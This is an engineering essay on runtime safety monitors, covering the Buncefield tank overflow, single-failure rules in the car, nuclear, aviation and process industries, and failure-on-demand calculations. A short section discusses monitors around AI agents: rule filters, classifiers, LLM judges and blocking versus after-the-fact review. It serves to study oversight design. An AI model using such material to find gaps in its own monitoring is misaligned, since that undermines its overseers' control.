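# Runtime safety monitors that act after a hazard begins: single points of failure, independence and proof of reliability

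## What a runtime monitor does, and the ways it can fail

A runtime monitor is a component that watches another system, called the primary system, while it is running and intervenes, or calls for intervention, when it detects a hazard. A hazard is a state or course of events that leads to harm unless something intervenes. Examples of monitors include the trip switch that keeps a fuel tank from overflowing, the automatic emergency brake in a car and the software filter that checks what a chatbot is about to write. The primary system does the useful work, and its misbehaviour can start a hazard. A monitor rarely has to act, so its failure can go unnoticed for months or years. Engineers try to avoid single points of failure, which are parts whose failure alone is enough to cause the harm. It is hard to settle whether a monitor is one, because its failure to act causes no harm until something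 else has gone wrong.

### From hazard to safe state

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had a level gauge and a separate trip switch, and both failed on the same night in December 2005. The two British regulators of major accident hazards, together called the Competent Authority, published the official account, *Buncefield*, in 2011.

The tank could hold 6 million litres of petrol. The gauge measured the rising level and showed it on a screen in the control room. It had three alarms at successively higher levels, and the supervisors relied on them to know when to act. The pipeline, gauge, screen and supervisors made up the primary system. The monitor was an independent high-level switch set above the gauge's highest alarm level. If the floating lid inside the tank rose far enough to lift a hanging weight, the weight would raise a magnet, which would operate an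 electrical switch. The switch would sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

The hazard in such a tank is that the level keeps rising without anyone in the control room knowing. When the petrol reaches the switch, there is a demand on the switch, meaning that a hazard has begun and the monitor must act. The monitor works in three steps: the lid lifts the weight (detection), a circuit changes state (decision) and the valves close (intervention). If every step works, the tank ends up in a safe state, full but no longer filling. Lundteigen and Rausand (2018), in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides on safety-critical systems, call the hardware for these steps a sensor, a logic solver and a final element, such as a valve. In a simple chain like the one on Tank 912, a fault in any of these pieces disables the whole chain.

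The chain also has to finish in time. After the accident, the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), made up of regulators, industry and trade unions, worked through an example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The tank is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. PSLG allows two minutes from the trip to a complete stop of the flow, which leaves time for someone to close a second valve if the trip fails. In two minutes, 40 cubic metres come in and raise the level by 8 centimetres, so the trip point can be no higher than 19.92 metres, and must be lower if the liquid surges or expands. At full flow, a working switch set at 19.96 metres could trip and the tank could still overflow. If the monitor only raises an alarm, a person has to notice it, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out before what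 PSLG calls the "point of no return".

The safe state is easy to name for a tank, but Lundteigen and Rausand point out that this is not always so. They ask whether it is always safe to stop a train or turn off an aircraft's engine. If activating the monitor by accident is always safe, engineers can design it so that a loss of power triggers it. If accidental activation could be dangerous, they may need a monitor that requires power to act, which a power cut would disable.

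On the night of the accident, the gauge's reading froze at 03:05 while petrol kept flowing in. The three gauge alarms depended on that reading and therefore did not sound. The petrol rose to the high-level switch, which also did not respond, and by 05:37 it was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, shortly after 06:01. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

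### Silence, false alarms and harmful interventions

The switch on Tank 912 did nothing when a demand occurred, which is how most people imagine a monitor failing. A monitor also fails if it responds too late or stops too early, like a fire pump that stops while the fire is still burning. A monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not prevent the harm, given that a demand has occurred.

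A monitor can also act when no hazard exists, which is called a false alarm or, in process engineering, a spurious trip. Sometimes a component operates by itself. In other cases the sensor picks up something that resembles a hazard. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* (Lundteigen and Rausand) gives the examples of sunlight that sets off a fire detector and a real flame from a welder's torch. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, counts such an activation as a safe failure, on the view that it leaves the equipment in its safe state. But their earlier article, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry* (2008), lists lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during restart as consequences. People also stop trusting a monitor that repeatedly gives false alarms.

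Protecting a monitor against silent failures, in which it doesn't act when it should, tends to make false alarms more common. Suppose a pipeline has two shutdown valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow. The protection is lost only if both valves stick open, but the pipeline halts if either one closes by mistake. More generally, a system that acts when *k* of its *n* channels signal a hazard tolerates *n − k* silent channels and *k − 1* false ones. If it needs one signal out of three, it tolerates two silent channels but no false ones. If it needs two out of three, it tolerates one silent channel and one false one.

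An intervention that itself does harm is worse than a needless stop. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates during normal driving, and a valve that closes without cause on the outlet of a production separator, the vessel in which an oil installation separates the fluids coming from its wells. Pakonen et al. (2021) warn that the spurious actuation of a safety system in a nuclear plant can challenge more than one of the barriers against an accident at once.

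Harmful interventions can also happen during a real emergency, and Buncefield seems to have had one. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firefighting water pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, and investigators thought a spark from the starting pump had probably ignited it. Pressing the button was reasonable, and another spark might well have ignited a cloud that size soon afterwards. Even so, one official recommendation after the accident was that operators of similar sites review the location and protection of their firefighting pumps and emergency switches.

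Silence is the only one of these failures that needs a hazard before it can hurt anyone. The argument that a monitor's failure is harmless until something else goes wrong therefore applies only to silence. An airbag that inflates on an empty road can cause a crash with no other fault present, so its designers have to treat unprompted inflation as they would a fault in the steering.

### Broken monitors and monitors that do not recognise the case

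A monitor may fail to respond to a hazard because it is broken, or because it is working but does not detect the hazard.

The high-level switch on Tank 912 at Buncefield was, in effect, broken. Its manufacturer had fitted a test lever that set off the alarm circuit when raised, just as the tank's floating lid would have done. Lowering the lever was useful only on tanks where the switch guarded against too little fuel. On Tank 912 it disabled the switch, so a padlock had to hold the lever level between tests. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so after a test the lever either stayed in the disabled position or could drop into it. Nobody could notice this in daily operation, because a disabled switch behaves the same as a working one until the petrol reaches the level that should set off the alarm.

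This is a latent fault, which is already present but shows no effect until a demand occurs. PSLG calls for periodic tests, known as proof tests, because overfill protection may lie dormant for many years and can develop faults that nobody sees. Other faults are detected immediately. For example, many pressure sensors report their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, and the logic registers a fault as soon as the signal disappears or leaves that range.

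The other explanation is that the monitor has a blind spot, a kind of hazard that it misses even when it is working as built. Automatic emergency brakes in cars are an example. According to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, clothing that makes pedestrians conspicuous to drivers may make them invisible to automatic braking. In the test, which Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says* describes in detail, researchers drove three 2023 car models at 25 miles per hour towards a dummy crossing the track, varying its clothing and the lighting. Two of the three cars hit the dummy in most of the trials, although as far as anyone reported, nothing in them was out of order.

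A monitor with a blind spot can still be worth having. Earlier IIHS research found that pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall. Not all models share the same weakness, either. When the motoring organisation AAA tested such systems at night in 2025, the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

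Monitors that learn from examples are especially prone to blind spots. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, explain that such a component generalises from a finite set of training data, so its output can be wrong even when its developers designed and implemented it correctly. Simple devices have blind spots too. The gauge alarms at Buncefield compared the reading with fixed limits, so they did not detect that it had stopped changing in the middle of a delivery. Later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. At Buncefield the gauge was broken but the alarm logic was not, so whether this was a fault or a blind spot depends partly on whether the gauge counts as part of the monitor.

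The difference determines what testing can show. A proof test simulates a demand and reveals whether the parts it exercises work on that day. Technicians repeat the same test at intervals because a part that moved freely in June may have seized by July. Repeating the same test does not reveal blind spots, however. Repeated success with a dummy in a dark coat does not show whether the car will brake for someone in a reflective jacket. Finding blind spots requires varied tests, and somebody has to think of the right variation or encounter it on the road. Even varied tests at the factory cannot reveal whether the sensor on a particular car has since come loose.

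A test can reveal latent faults only in the parts it exercises. At Buncefield, raising the lever checked the alarm circuit but didn't move the floating lid, so the test would have missed a jammed lid. The test could also create the fault it was meant to find, because someone had to move the lever. The switch could therefore be inoperative despite a record of passed tests.

### Monitors around AI

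Developers place similar monitors around AI systems. The primary system may be an agent, a language model that takes actions such as running code or pressing buttons on a computer screen. Fixed rules can forbid certain commands, and a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, can flag suspicious ones. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads a proposed action or a whole transcript and returns a verdict on it. A blocking monitor must approve each action before the agent carries it out, while an after-the-fact monitor reviews completed actions and can only limit or reverse the damage.

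Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and guard them at runtime with either conventional software or AI that differs from the AI it guards. Where a language model performs most of a system's functions, they expect the checking will probably involve more AI. They add that correct behaviour is hard even to specify for general-purpose agents. Such an agent has no single quantity to monitor, like the level in a tank, which leaves far more room for blind spots.

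The safe state is also less obvious for a software agent. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) discusses AI that controls physical equipment, where unexpected behaviour by the AI becomes a demand on a separate safety function. Some plants have no separate safety function, so the monitor must hand control back to an older, trusted controller. For those plants, the paper requires evidence that the monitor will hand over before the system becomes unsafe, that the older controller can then keep it safe, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the older controller fail. A software agent may have no such controller. Halting one halfway through moving a company's records could leave the records in a worse state than finishing the move or never starting it.

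### One failure or two

Those who deny that a monitor is a single point of failure start from normal operation, when everything else is working. The switch on Tank 912 could be out of action for months without a spill, because the gauge and the supervisors kept the level within limits. Harm requires both a hazard and a monitor that fails to act, so its frequency is the frequency of demands multiplied by the PFD. The product can be very small even when each factor is only moderately small, which is why engineers add monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for defence in depth so that single failures cannot cause accidents. It would also be odd to say that fitting a trip switch to an unprotected tank gives it a new single point of failure, when the switch plainly makes the tank safer.

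On the opposing view, only the safeguards that remain once the hazard begins count. From 03:05 that morning, the switch was the only automatic device meant to keep the rising petrol from reaching the vents in the roof. It was already inoperable, so one stuck gauge was enough to make the tank overflow. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and supervisors or the contractor had dealt with the symptoms without finding the cause. The Competent Authority observed that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was so often out of order.

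People on either side can agree on every fact about Buncefield and still disagree, because they start counting at different moments. Multiplying the probabilities of the two failures is valid if the failures are unrelated and somebody knows both probabilities. At Buncefield, the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck, and none of the site's staff knew that the switch needed its padlock.

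## Whether a monitor's failure counts as a single point of failure

Engineers can state this disagreement precisely using cut sets. A cut set is a group of failures or events that together are enough to cause an accident. For a tank with one gauge and one trip, {gauge sticks, trip fails} is a cut set for an overflow, and neither failure is enough by itself. Once the gauge has stuck, or someone assumes for the analysis that it has, only {trip fails} remains, and the trip is a single point of failure.

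Car makers, nuclear engineers, aircraft designers and chemical engineers have different rules about which failures to assume and which to count. A hypothetical tank whose overflow could kill several people makes the rules easier to compare. Its gauge sticks unnoticed during filling about once in 100,000 operating hours, or roughly once in eleven years. The only other protection is a high-level trip with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 100. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 10 million hours, or once in 1,100 years.

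### Road vehicles: counting the faults

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, sorts faults by how many must occur before the vehicle breaks a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement such as that the car must not accelerate unless the driver asks it to. The chip maker Microchip paraphrases the categories in its product documentation. They depend on the term "safety mechanism", which means anything built to detect faults or control failures and so includes a runtime monitor. A single-point failure comes from a fault in a part that no safety mechanism covers, and it leads directly to the violation of a safety goal. If a mechanism covers a part incompletely, the portion it does not cover is a residual fault. A multiple-point fault does harm only together with other, independent faults. Microchip's example is a fault in a safety-related part combined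 with a fault in the mechanism meant to handle it. A multiple-point fault is latent if neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices it within a set interval.

Under this classification, a failed trip mechanism is a latent fault rather than a single-point fault. Those who deny that a monitor is a single point of failure hold almost exactly this position.

Whether a monitor's fault is a single-point fault can depend on which part of the monitor fails. Grosse, Hampton and colleagues divide safety mechanisms into active and passive parts in *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*. Their example is a small on-chip buffer memory protected by an error-correcting code. An encoder adds seven check bits to each 32-bit word entering the memory. When the word leaves, a decoder compares it with the check bits, repairs certain errors and reports them. The decoder's active part is the repair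 logic. Every word passes through it, so a fault there can corrupt a correct word even when the memory is working. Faults in the active part can therefore be single-point faults. The passive part only drives the signals that report errors. If it fails, the data still come out correct, and harm also requires a memory error. Of the decoder's 1,040 possible faults, 986 were in the active part.

Whether a part is active or passive depends on the harm in question. The trip on the invented tank can close a valve but cannot pump petrol, so it is passive with respect to an overflow. If slamming the valve shut could burst the pipeline, the trip would be active with respect to a burst. An automatic emergency brake is passive with respect to hitting a pedestrian but active with respect to a collision from behind.

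Engineers turn the categories into two percentages. With λ for the rate at which faults occur:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ of single-point and residual faults) ÷ (λ of all faults in safety-related hardware)

latent fault metric = 1 − (λ of latent faults) ÷ (λ of all faults in safety-related hardware − λ of single-point and residual faults)

The targets in ISO 26262 depend on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D for the most serious risks. The single-point fault metric should reach 90 per cent at ASIL B, 97 per cent at C and 99 per cent at D. The latent fault metric should reach 60, 80 and 90 per cent at the same levels. At ASIL D, single-point and residual faults may therefore make up to 1 per cent of the total, and latent faults up to 10 per cent of the rest.

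Grosse and colleagues first made the cautious assumption that every fault in the decoder's active part could violate the safety goal, which gave the memory a score of 85.35 per cent on the single-point fault metric. Closer analysis showed that only about half of those faults could violate the goal, and that the design already controlled more than a third of that half. The score rose to 90.60 per cent, just enough for ASIL B if the target applied to the memory alone. When they repeated the calculation for a memory with 1,024 entries instead of 16, the score rose to 97.17 per cent because the protected memory had grown faster than the unprotected control logic. Yet the number of possible faults in that logic had grown from 658 to 17,466. The percentage can therefore improve even as the number of faults that can do harm on their own increases. ISO 26262 also sets a target for the absolute rate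 at which random hardware failures violate a safety goal, which at ASIL D is less than once in 100 million hours.

The number of faults that stay hidden depends partly on which of a monitor's outputs the system uses. Grosse and colleagues studied a second decoder, inside a microcontroller. Using only the double-error signal covered 40 per cent of the passive part's multiple-point faults. Using the single-error signal as well raised coverage to 89.5 per cent, with no change to the circuit.

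A car engineer would therefore accept the lone trip on the invented tank in principle, but would ask how soon anyone would notice if it failed. If only an annual test could reveal the failure, the trip would probably do badly on the latent fault metric. Whether its failure counts as a single-point fault also depends on where the engineer draws the system boundary. If a supplier sells the trip as a separate product whose safety goal is to stop the flow when the level is high, a failed trip violates that goal directly and is therefore a single-point fault.

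### Nuclear power: assuming the hazard

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* define a single failure as an occurrence that results in the "loss of capability of a component to perform its intended safety functions". The definition does not mention harm, so a trip that stops working is a single failure from that moment, even if the reactor runs smoothly for years afterward. Several failures that result from one occurrence also count as a single failure.

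Criterion 21 requires the protection system to have enough redundancy and independence that "no single failure results in loss of the protection function". A single trip cannot meet this requirement, however low its probability of failure on demand.

*Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a study for Canada's nuclear regulator, explains what designers have to assume. Designers begin with a postulated initiating event, such as a large break in a coolant pipe. They add every failure that causes the event or results from it, and every identifiable failure that no test would detect. The safety system must still do its job after one more failure, with all its consequences. On Tank 912 at Buncefield, a nuclear analyst would have had to assume that the floating lid had already jammed, because the lever test never moved it.

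Operators expect many of the initiating events. The *General Design Criteria* define a class of "anticipated operational occurrences", which designers expect at least once in the life of a plant, such as a turbine trip or the loss of all power from the grid. The protection system must respond automatically to these and to a single malfunction of the control system, such as the accidental withdrawal of control rods. Multiplying by a small hazard probability makes little sense when the hazard is almost certain to occur.

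A second switch on the invented tank would satisfy the basic criterion, but only while both were in service. Criterion 21 also requires that taking a channel out of service leave the minimum redundancy intact, unless the designer can demonstrate acceptable reliability another way. This suggests using three switches. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in design requirements that Basic and Vrbanic quote, also counts spurious action as a mode of failure. If a needless shutdown were dangerous too, the system would have to act on a vote among the switches. Requiring two out of three to agree is the smallest arrangement that tolerates both one switch that fails to signal and one that signals falsely. A fourth switch would maintain that protection while one was being repaired.

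Even nuclear engineers do not assume that every component can fail. They distinguish active components, such as pumps, which have to operate, from passive ones, such as pipes, which do not. (The terms mean something different when applied to the parts of a car's safety mechanism.) Under the IAEA requirements, designers may leave out the failure of a passive component if they can justify, with high confidence, that the failure is very unlikely and that the initiating event would not affect the component. The US criteria leave open when designers must consider passive failures in fluid systems. These exceptions bring probability into a criterion that otherwise ignores it.

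Standard 379 from the engineering association IEEE (1988) explains how to apply the single-failure criterion but leaves it to others to decide where it applies. The criterion is a policy for functions that regulators are not willing to lose. It does not mean that a trip with no backup is useless, or that every industry should forbid one.

### Aviation: limiting how long a fault can hide

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules requires that no single failure result in a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a condition must also be extremely improbable, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), treats any "set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent from each other"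 as a single failure. Failures of a gauge and a trip therefore count as one failure until the applicant for certification shows that they are independent.

Once the applicant has shown this, a stuck gauge and a dead trip count as two failures, and the lone trip passes the single-failure test. But a dead trip can go unnoticed for thousands of hours. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which amended the rule, describes an aircraft in that state as "one active failure away from a catastrophic accident". An average risk of one in a billion across the whole fleet can hide the higher risk to a few unprotected aircraft.

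The amendment took effect on 26 September 2024. It added requirements for every catastrophic combination of two failures in which either failure could stay hidden for more than one flight:

- Further fault tolerance must be impractical.
- Once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be remote, on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.
- The probabilities of all the hidden failures that could combine with a given active failure must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

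A design exactly at both numerical limits still allows catastrophe too often. If the hidden failure has a probability of 10⁻³ and the active failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour, catastrophe occurs at 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the allowed rate. Under the FAA's guidance, if the hidden failure has a probability of 10⁻³, the remaining risk must be about 10⁻⁶ per hour or lower. If the remaining risk is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the hidden failure must have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁴.

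The hypothetical tank does badly against these limits if they are applied hour for hour. Its gauge just passes, at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. But if hidden faults account for the trip's whole PFD, the trip is out of action ten times as often as the rule allows, and overflows occur a hundred times as often as allowed. A more reliable trip would bring both figures within the limits, but the applicant would still have to argue that a second switch was impractical, which is hard to imagine for a petrol tank.

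The FAA requires applicants to eliminate hidden failures as far as is practical, for example by fitting equipment that reports them to the crew. For those that remain, it prefers automatic checks or checks by the pilots to scheduled maintenance at long intervals. It accepts a hidden failure as sufficiently limited if the failure rate multiplied by the time it can go undetected is no more than 1 in 1,000. For example, a part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours.

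The FAA first proposed making 1 in 1,000 a legal limit for every significant hidden failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a failure that could do harm only in combination with three or four others. The FAA agreed and moved the figure to its guidance, keeping it as a legal limit only for the catastrophic pairs. At Garmin's request, it also exempted applicants from having to eliminate or minimise a hidden failure if the system would still meet the requirements for catastrophic and hazardous conditions, assuming that failure had already happened. This resembles the nuclear engineers' method, but it is optional.

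The FAA occasionally permits a monitor with no backup. It does not generally accept a design in which one failure, combined with an operating or environmental condition, leads to catastrophe, but it makes limited exceptions for systems that protect against such a condition. Its example is the equipment that detects and suppresses cargo compartment fires. Each single failure that disables this equipment must occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, the standard for a major failure condition.

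### Process industry: giving credit for reliability

A spill at one chemical plant may ruin a day's production, while a spill at another may kill people in the next street. Chemical engineers therefore begin with how bad the accident would be and how often they could tolerate it. IEC 61511 is their standard for automatic safety systems, and many companies apply it through layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often an initiating event occurs and multiplies by the PFD of each protective layer:

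frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a company compares the estimated frequency of a hazardous event with the frequency it considers tolerable. The company can count a protection layer in that estimate only if the layer could stop the event by itself, is independent of the initiating event and the other layers, and can be tested. LOPA has no rule against relying on a single layer.

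IEC 61511 grades automatic trips by safety integrity level (SIL). The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 for a SIL 1 trip, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for SIL 2, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 3. Under the 2016 edition, a trip that rarely has to act can reach SIL 2 with a single channel, but a SIL 3 trip must also keep working after at least one hardware fault.

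The gauge on the invented tank sticks 0.088 times a year, so with a trip whose PFD is 1 in 100, the tank overflows about 0.0009 times a year. A company that tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years can rely on that trip alone, but if it tolerates only one in 100,000 years, it has to make overflows about 90 times rarer by improving the trip, adding another layer or both.

The answer is only as reliable as the estimate of how often the initiating event occurs. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck about once a week. At 50 demands a year, a trip with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in 100 would let a tank overflow about every two years, unless the supervisors caught the problem first. PFD is also the wrong measure at that rate, because IEC 61511 uses it only for monitors that have to act no more than once a year. Engineers judge monitors that have to act more often by their failures per hour.

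### What decides the matter

The single trip passes the fault count used for cars, fails the nuclear criterion, misses aviation's numerical limits and is good enough for some chemical companies. Its reliability is the same in each case, but the verdicts differ because each profession makes a different assumption about how much has already gone wrong. How much should be assumed for a particular system depends on a few facts about the monitor and the hazard.

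A monitor that can start the hazard itself is a single point of failure however one counts. Examples are a decoder that corrupts good data and an airbag that inflates on an empty road. The *General Design Criteria* require firefighting systems to be designed so that their rupture or accidental operation does not significantly impair the safety equipment around them. The FAA also expects applicants to assess the unwanted operation of warning systems, including nuisance alerts.

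An event that both starts the hazard and disables the monitor is a cut set with only one member. Suppose the trip on the invented tank took its reading from the gauge. A stuck gauge would both cause the overfilling and disable the trip, and the PFD of 1 in 100 would be meaningless. The three gauge alarms at Buncefield had this weakness. The FAA instructs applicants to look for any event that could damage both a system and its safeguard. Its examples include loss of power, fluid contamination, sensors shared by several systems and maintenance errors. Criterion 24 of the *General Design Criteria* requires that if a component shared by the control and protection systems fails, what remains must still meet every reliability and independence requirement for a protection system.

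The longer a monitor's fault stays hidden, the more likely the hazard is to arrive in the meantime. If a failed trip sets off an alarm immediately, the operator can stop filling, and an overflow requires the gauge to stick within the same few minutes. If nobody discovers the failure until the annual test, the gauge could stick at any time over a period of up to a year. For a trip that fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability that it has already failed approaches 9 per cent by the day of the test, nearly 90 times the FAA's figure of 1 in 1,000. Prompt detection helps only if people can act on it. A fuel depot can turn deliveries away, but a crew over an ocean may only be able to shorten the exposure by landing early, a precaution the FAA mentions.

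The answer also depends on whether the hazard is a rare fault or an expected event. Under the FAA's guidance, applicants should usually assign a probability of 1 to a condition for which the aircraft is designed, such as flying on instruments in cloud, so the calculation depends only on the monitor's failure. At the other extreme, applicants need not combine a single failure with an extremely remote condition. For conditions between these extremes, someone has to find out how often the hazard occurs. At Buncefield, readings stuck 14 times in about 100 days, or nearly 6 times per 1,000 hours. If each had led to an overflow, that rate would be almost 600 times what the FAA would allow to follow a hidden failure.

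The argument that a monitor is not a single point of failure holds for a separate, passive monitor whose faults are soon found and whose hazard is rare. But the argument multiplies the frequency of demands on the monitor by the probability that it fails, and that frequency may not be fixed. If people put up with a bad gauge because they can fall back on a trip, as at Buncefield, having the trip makes demands on it more frequent, and some of the calculated reduction in risk is lost.

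It is right to start counting failures only once the hazard has begun if the hazard is an expected event, or if a fault in the monitor can stay hidden until then. But the count needs a limit, because the last safeguard is always a single point of failure once the others have failed, and a designer who kept assuming failures would reject every design. Nuclear engineers assume one failure in addition to the initiating event, its effects and the faults that no test can detect. That convention is reasonable for a reactor, but a fuel depot operator or a car maker could reasonably choose another.

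By December 2005 the switch on Tank 912 was clearly a single point of failure for any practical purpose, although an overflow still required two faults. The switch could not make petrol flow, and its missing padlock did not make the gauge stick. But the switch's fault could stay hidden for months, and the switch could be needed in any week.

### Hazards that begin with nothing broken

Counting faults works only if the hazard begins with a fault. ISO 21448, published in 2022 as a companion to ISO 26262, covers hazards that road vehicles create while every part works as built. These hazards may come from a design that cannot cope with a particular situation or from foreseeable misuse by the driver.

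Suppose a driving system with no broken parts mistakes a white trailer across the road for open sky and keeps going. If the sensor of the car's emergency brake is dead, the car hits the trailer. An engineer who classified faults in the usual way would have listed the dead sensor as latent, on the assumption that harm required a second fault in the driving system. But in this crash, the sensor is the only broken part in the car.

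The emergency brake might also have a blind spot for white trailers. A collision would then require no fault, and the single-point and latent fault metrics could both be perfect. As far as anyone reported, the two car models that kept hitting the dummy in reflective clothing had a similar blind spot and no fault.

The FAA's aviation guidance classes mistakes in a system's requirements or design as errors rather than failures, although they can cause failures. Exhaustive testing can find these errors in simple systems but may be impossible in complex ones. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a planned programme of checks on the requirements, design and implementation. This can give grounds for confidence, but it does not produce a probability that engineers could multiply by others.

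The FAA's treatment of operating conditions is a better model for these hazards than counting faults. A car built for city streets will sooner or later meet a pedestrian in a reflective jacket, so its designers should assume this will happen and plan for what follows. If the driver is not paying attention, avoiding a collision depends on the emergency brake. The same applies to a language-model agent that misreads an instruction and begins to delete the wrong files. No component has failed, and if such agents misread instructions every day, the monitor is in the same position as the switch on Tank 912. Its protection then depends on the share of those mistakes it catches in time, whether it misses the others because it is broken or because it does not recognise them.

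## How often a monitor fails when it is needed: hidden faults, missed cases and late responses

If a hazard is bound to occur eventually, the useful measure is how often the monitor fails to prevent harm. For rare hazards, that frequency is the number of demands on the monitor per year multiplied by its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) should cover missed cases and late responses as well as broken monitors. The usual formula covers only broken monitors, so its result can be correct for the hardware but much too low for the monitor's overall chance of failure.

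### Hidden faults and the interval between tests

A trip that passed its last proof test may have failed since. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures, meaning faults that would stop the trip from acting and that nothing reveals between tests. If λ is constant, the probability that the trip has failed by time *t* after a successful test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. This probability starts at zero and climbs almost in a straight line until the next test, at time τ, when it reaches about λτ. A demand can come at any moment in between, so the PFD is the average height of that line:

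average PFD ≈ λτ ÷ 2

Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this average is also the fraction of time the trip is out of action. When technicians find a dead trip at a yearly test, it has been dead for about six months on average.

Take a trip with λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or one such failure in 57 years, on a tank that needs it once in ten years:

| Time between tests | Chance that the trip has failed by the next test | Average PFD | Harmful events per year |
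|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7% | 0.0088 | 8.8×10⁻⁴ (one in about 1,100 years) |
| 5 years | 8.4% | 0.044 | 4.4×10⁻³ (one in about 230 years) |

Both rows use the same hardware. The formula multiplies λ by τ, so testing twice as often has the same benefit as using a trip that fails half as often.

A site with a single trip can hardly check λ against its own test results. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, at this failure rate, a device tested yearly would pass about 56 tests before failing one. A site with 25 such devices would have a failed test only about once every two years. Engineers therefore usually take λ from data pooled across many sites, where conditions may differ from their own.

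To calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a whole chain, engineers add the PFDs of the sensor, the logic and the valve. The parts rarely contribute equally. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) assume failure rates of 1×10⁻⁶ per hour for a pressure sensor, 1×10⁻⁷ for the logic and 3×10⁻⁶ for the valve. If technicians test all three at the same interval, the valve accounts for nearly three quarters of the PFD, and a better sensor would make little difference.

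### Tests that do not restore the monitor

The formula assumes that each test covers the whole monitor. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses invented figures to show what happens when some tests cover only part of it. A shutdown valve develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant stops for a full test only every four years, which gives a PFD of 0.032. Every three months, technicians can also move the valve partway without stopping the plant. This reveals a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, but not a valve that fails to close completely.

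The partial tests cut the PFD to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because the faults they miss occur at 0.007 a year and remain hidden until the full test. If the plant went 20 years without a full test, those faults alone would raise the average PFD to about 0.07.

The formula also assumes that the test leaves the monitor working, which the lever test on Tank 912 at Buncefield did not always do. If one test in 50 leaves a trip disabled until the next test, that adds 0.02 to the PFD, more than twice the contribution of hidden faults in the yearly row above. Testing more often does not reduce this 0.02, but changing the design can. After the accident, the switch's manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below its normal position.

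Known outages also add to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) if the plant keeps running during them. Lundteigen and Rausand consider two redundant channels that fail independently, each at 1×10⁻⁶ per hour, with yearly tests and month-long repairs. If the site disconnects both channels whenever it repairs one, the repairs contribute about 1.5×10⁻³ to the PFD, 57 times as much as the hidden faults. Keeping the healthy channel connected cuts the repair contribution to about 3.7×10⁻⁵.

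Buncefield's staff accepted much longer outages. They knew by the first week of April 2004 that the earlier switch on Tank 912 was not working but kept using the tank, and the contractor did not fit the new switch until 1 July. According to the Competent Authority, Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, ran without a working switch for at least nine months. If those months fell within a single year, the PFD for that year was at least 0.75, regardless of λ.

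### Rare demands and frequent ones

For each safety integrity level (SIL), IEC 61508 sets one band for the probability of failure on demand (PFD) and another for the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The PFD band applies when the safety function is needed no more than once a year, and the hourly band applies when it is needed more often. Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

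| SIL | PFD (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

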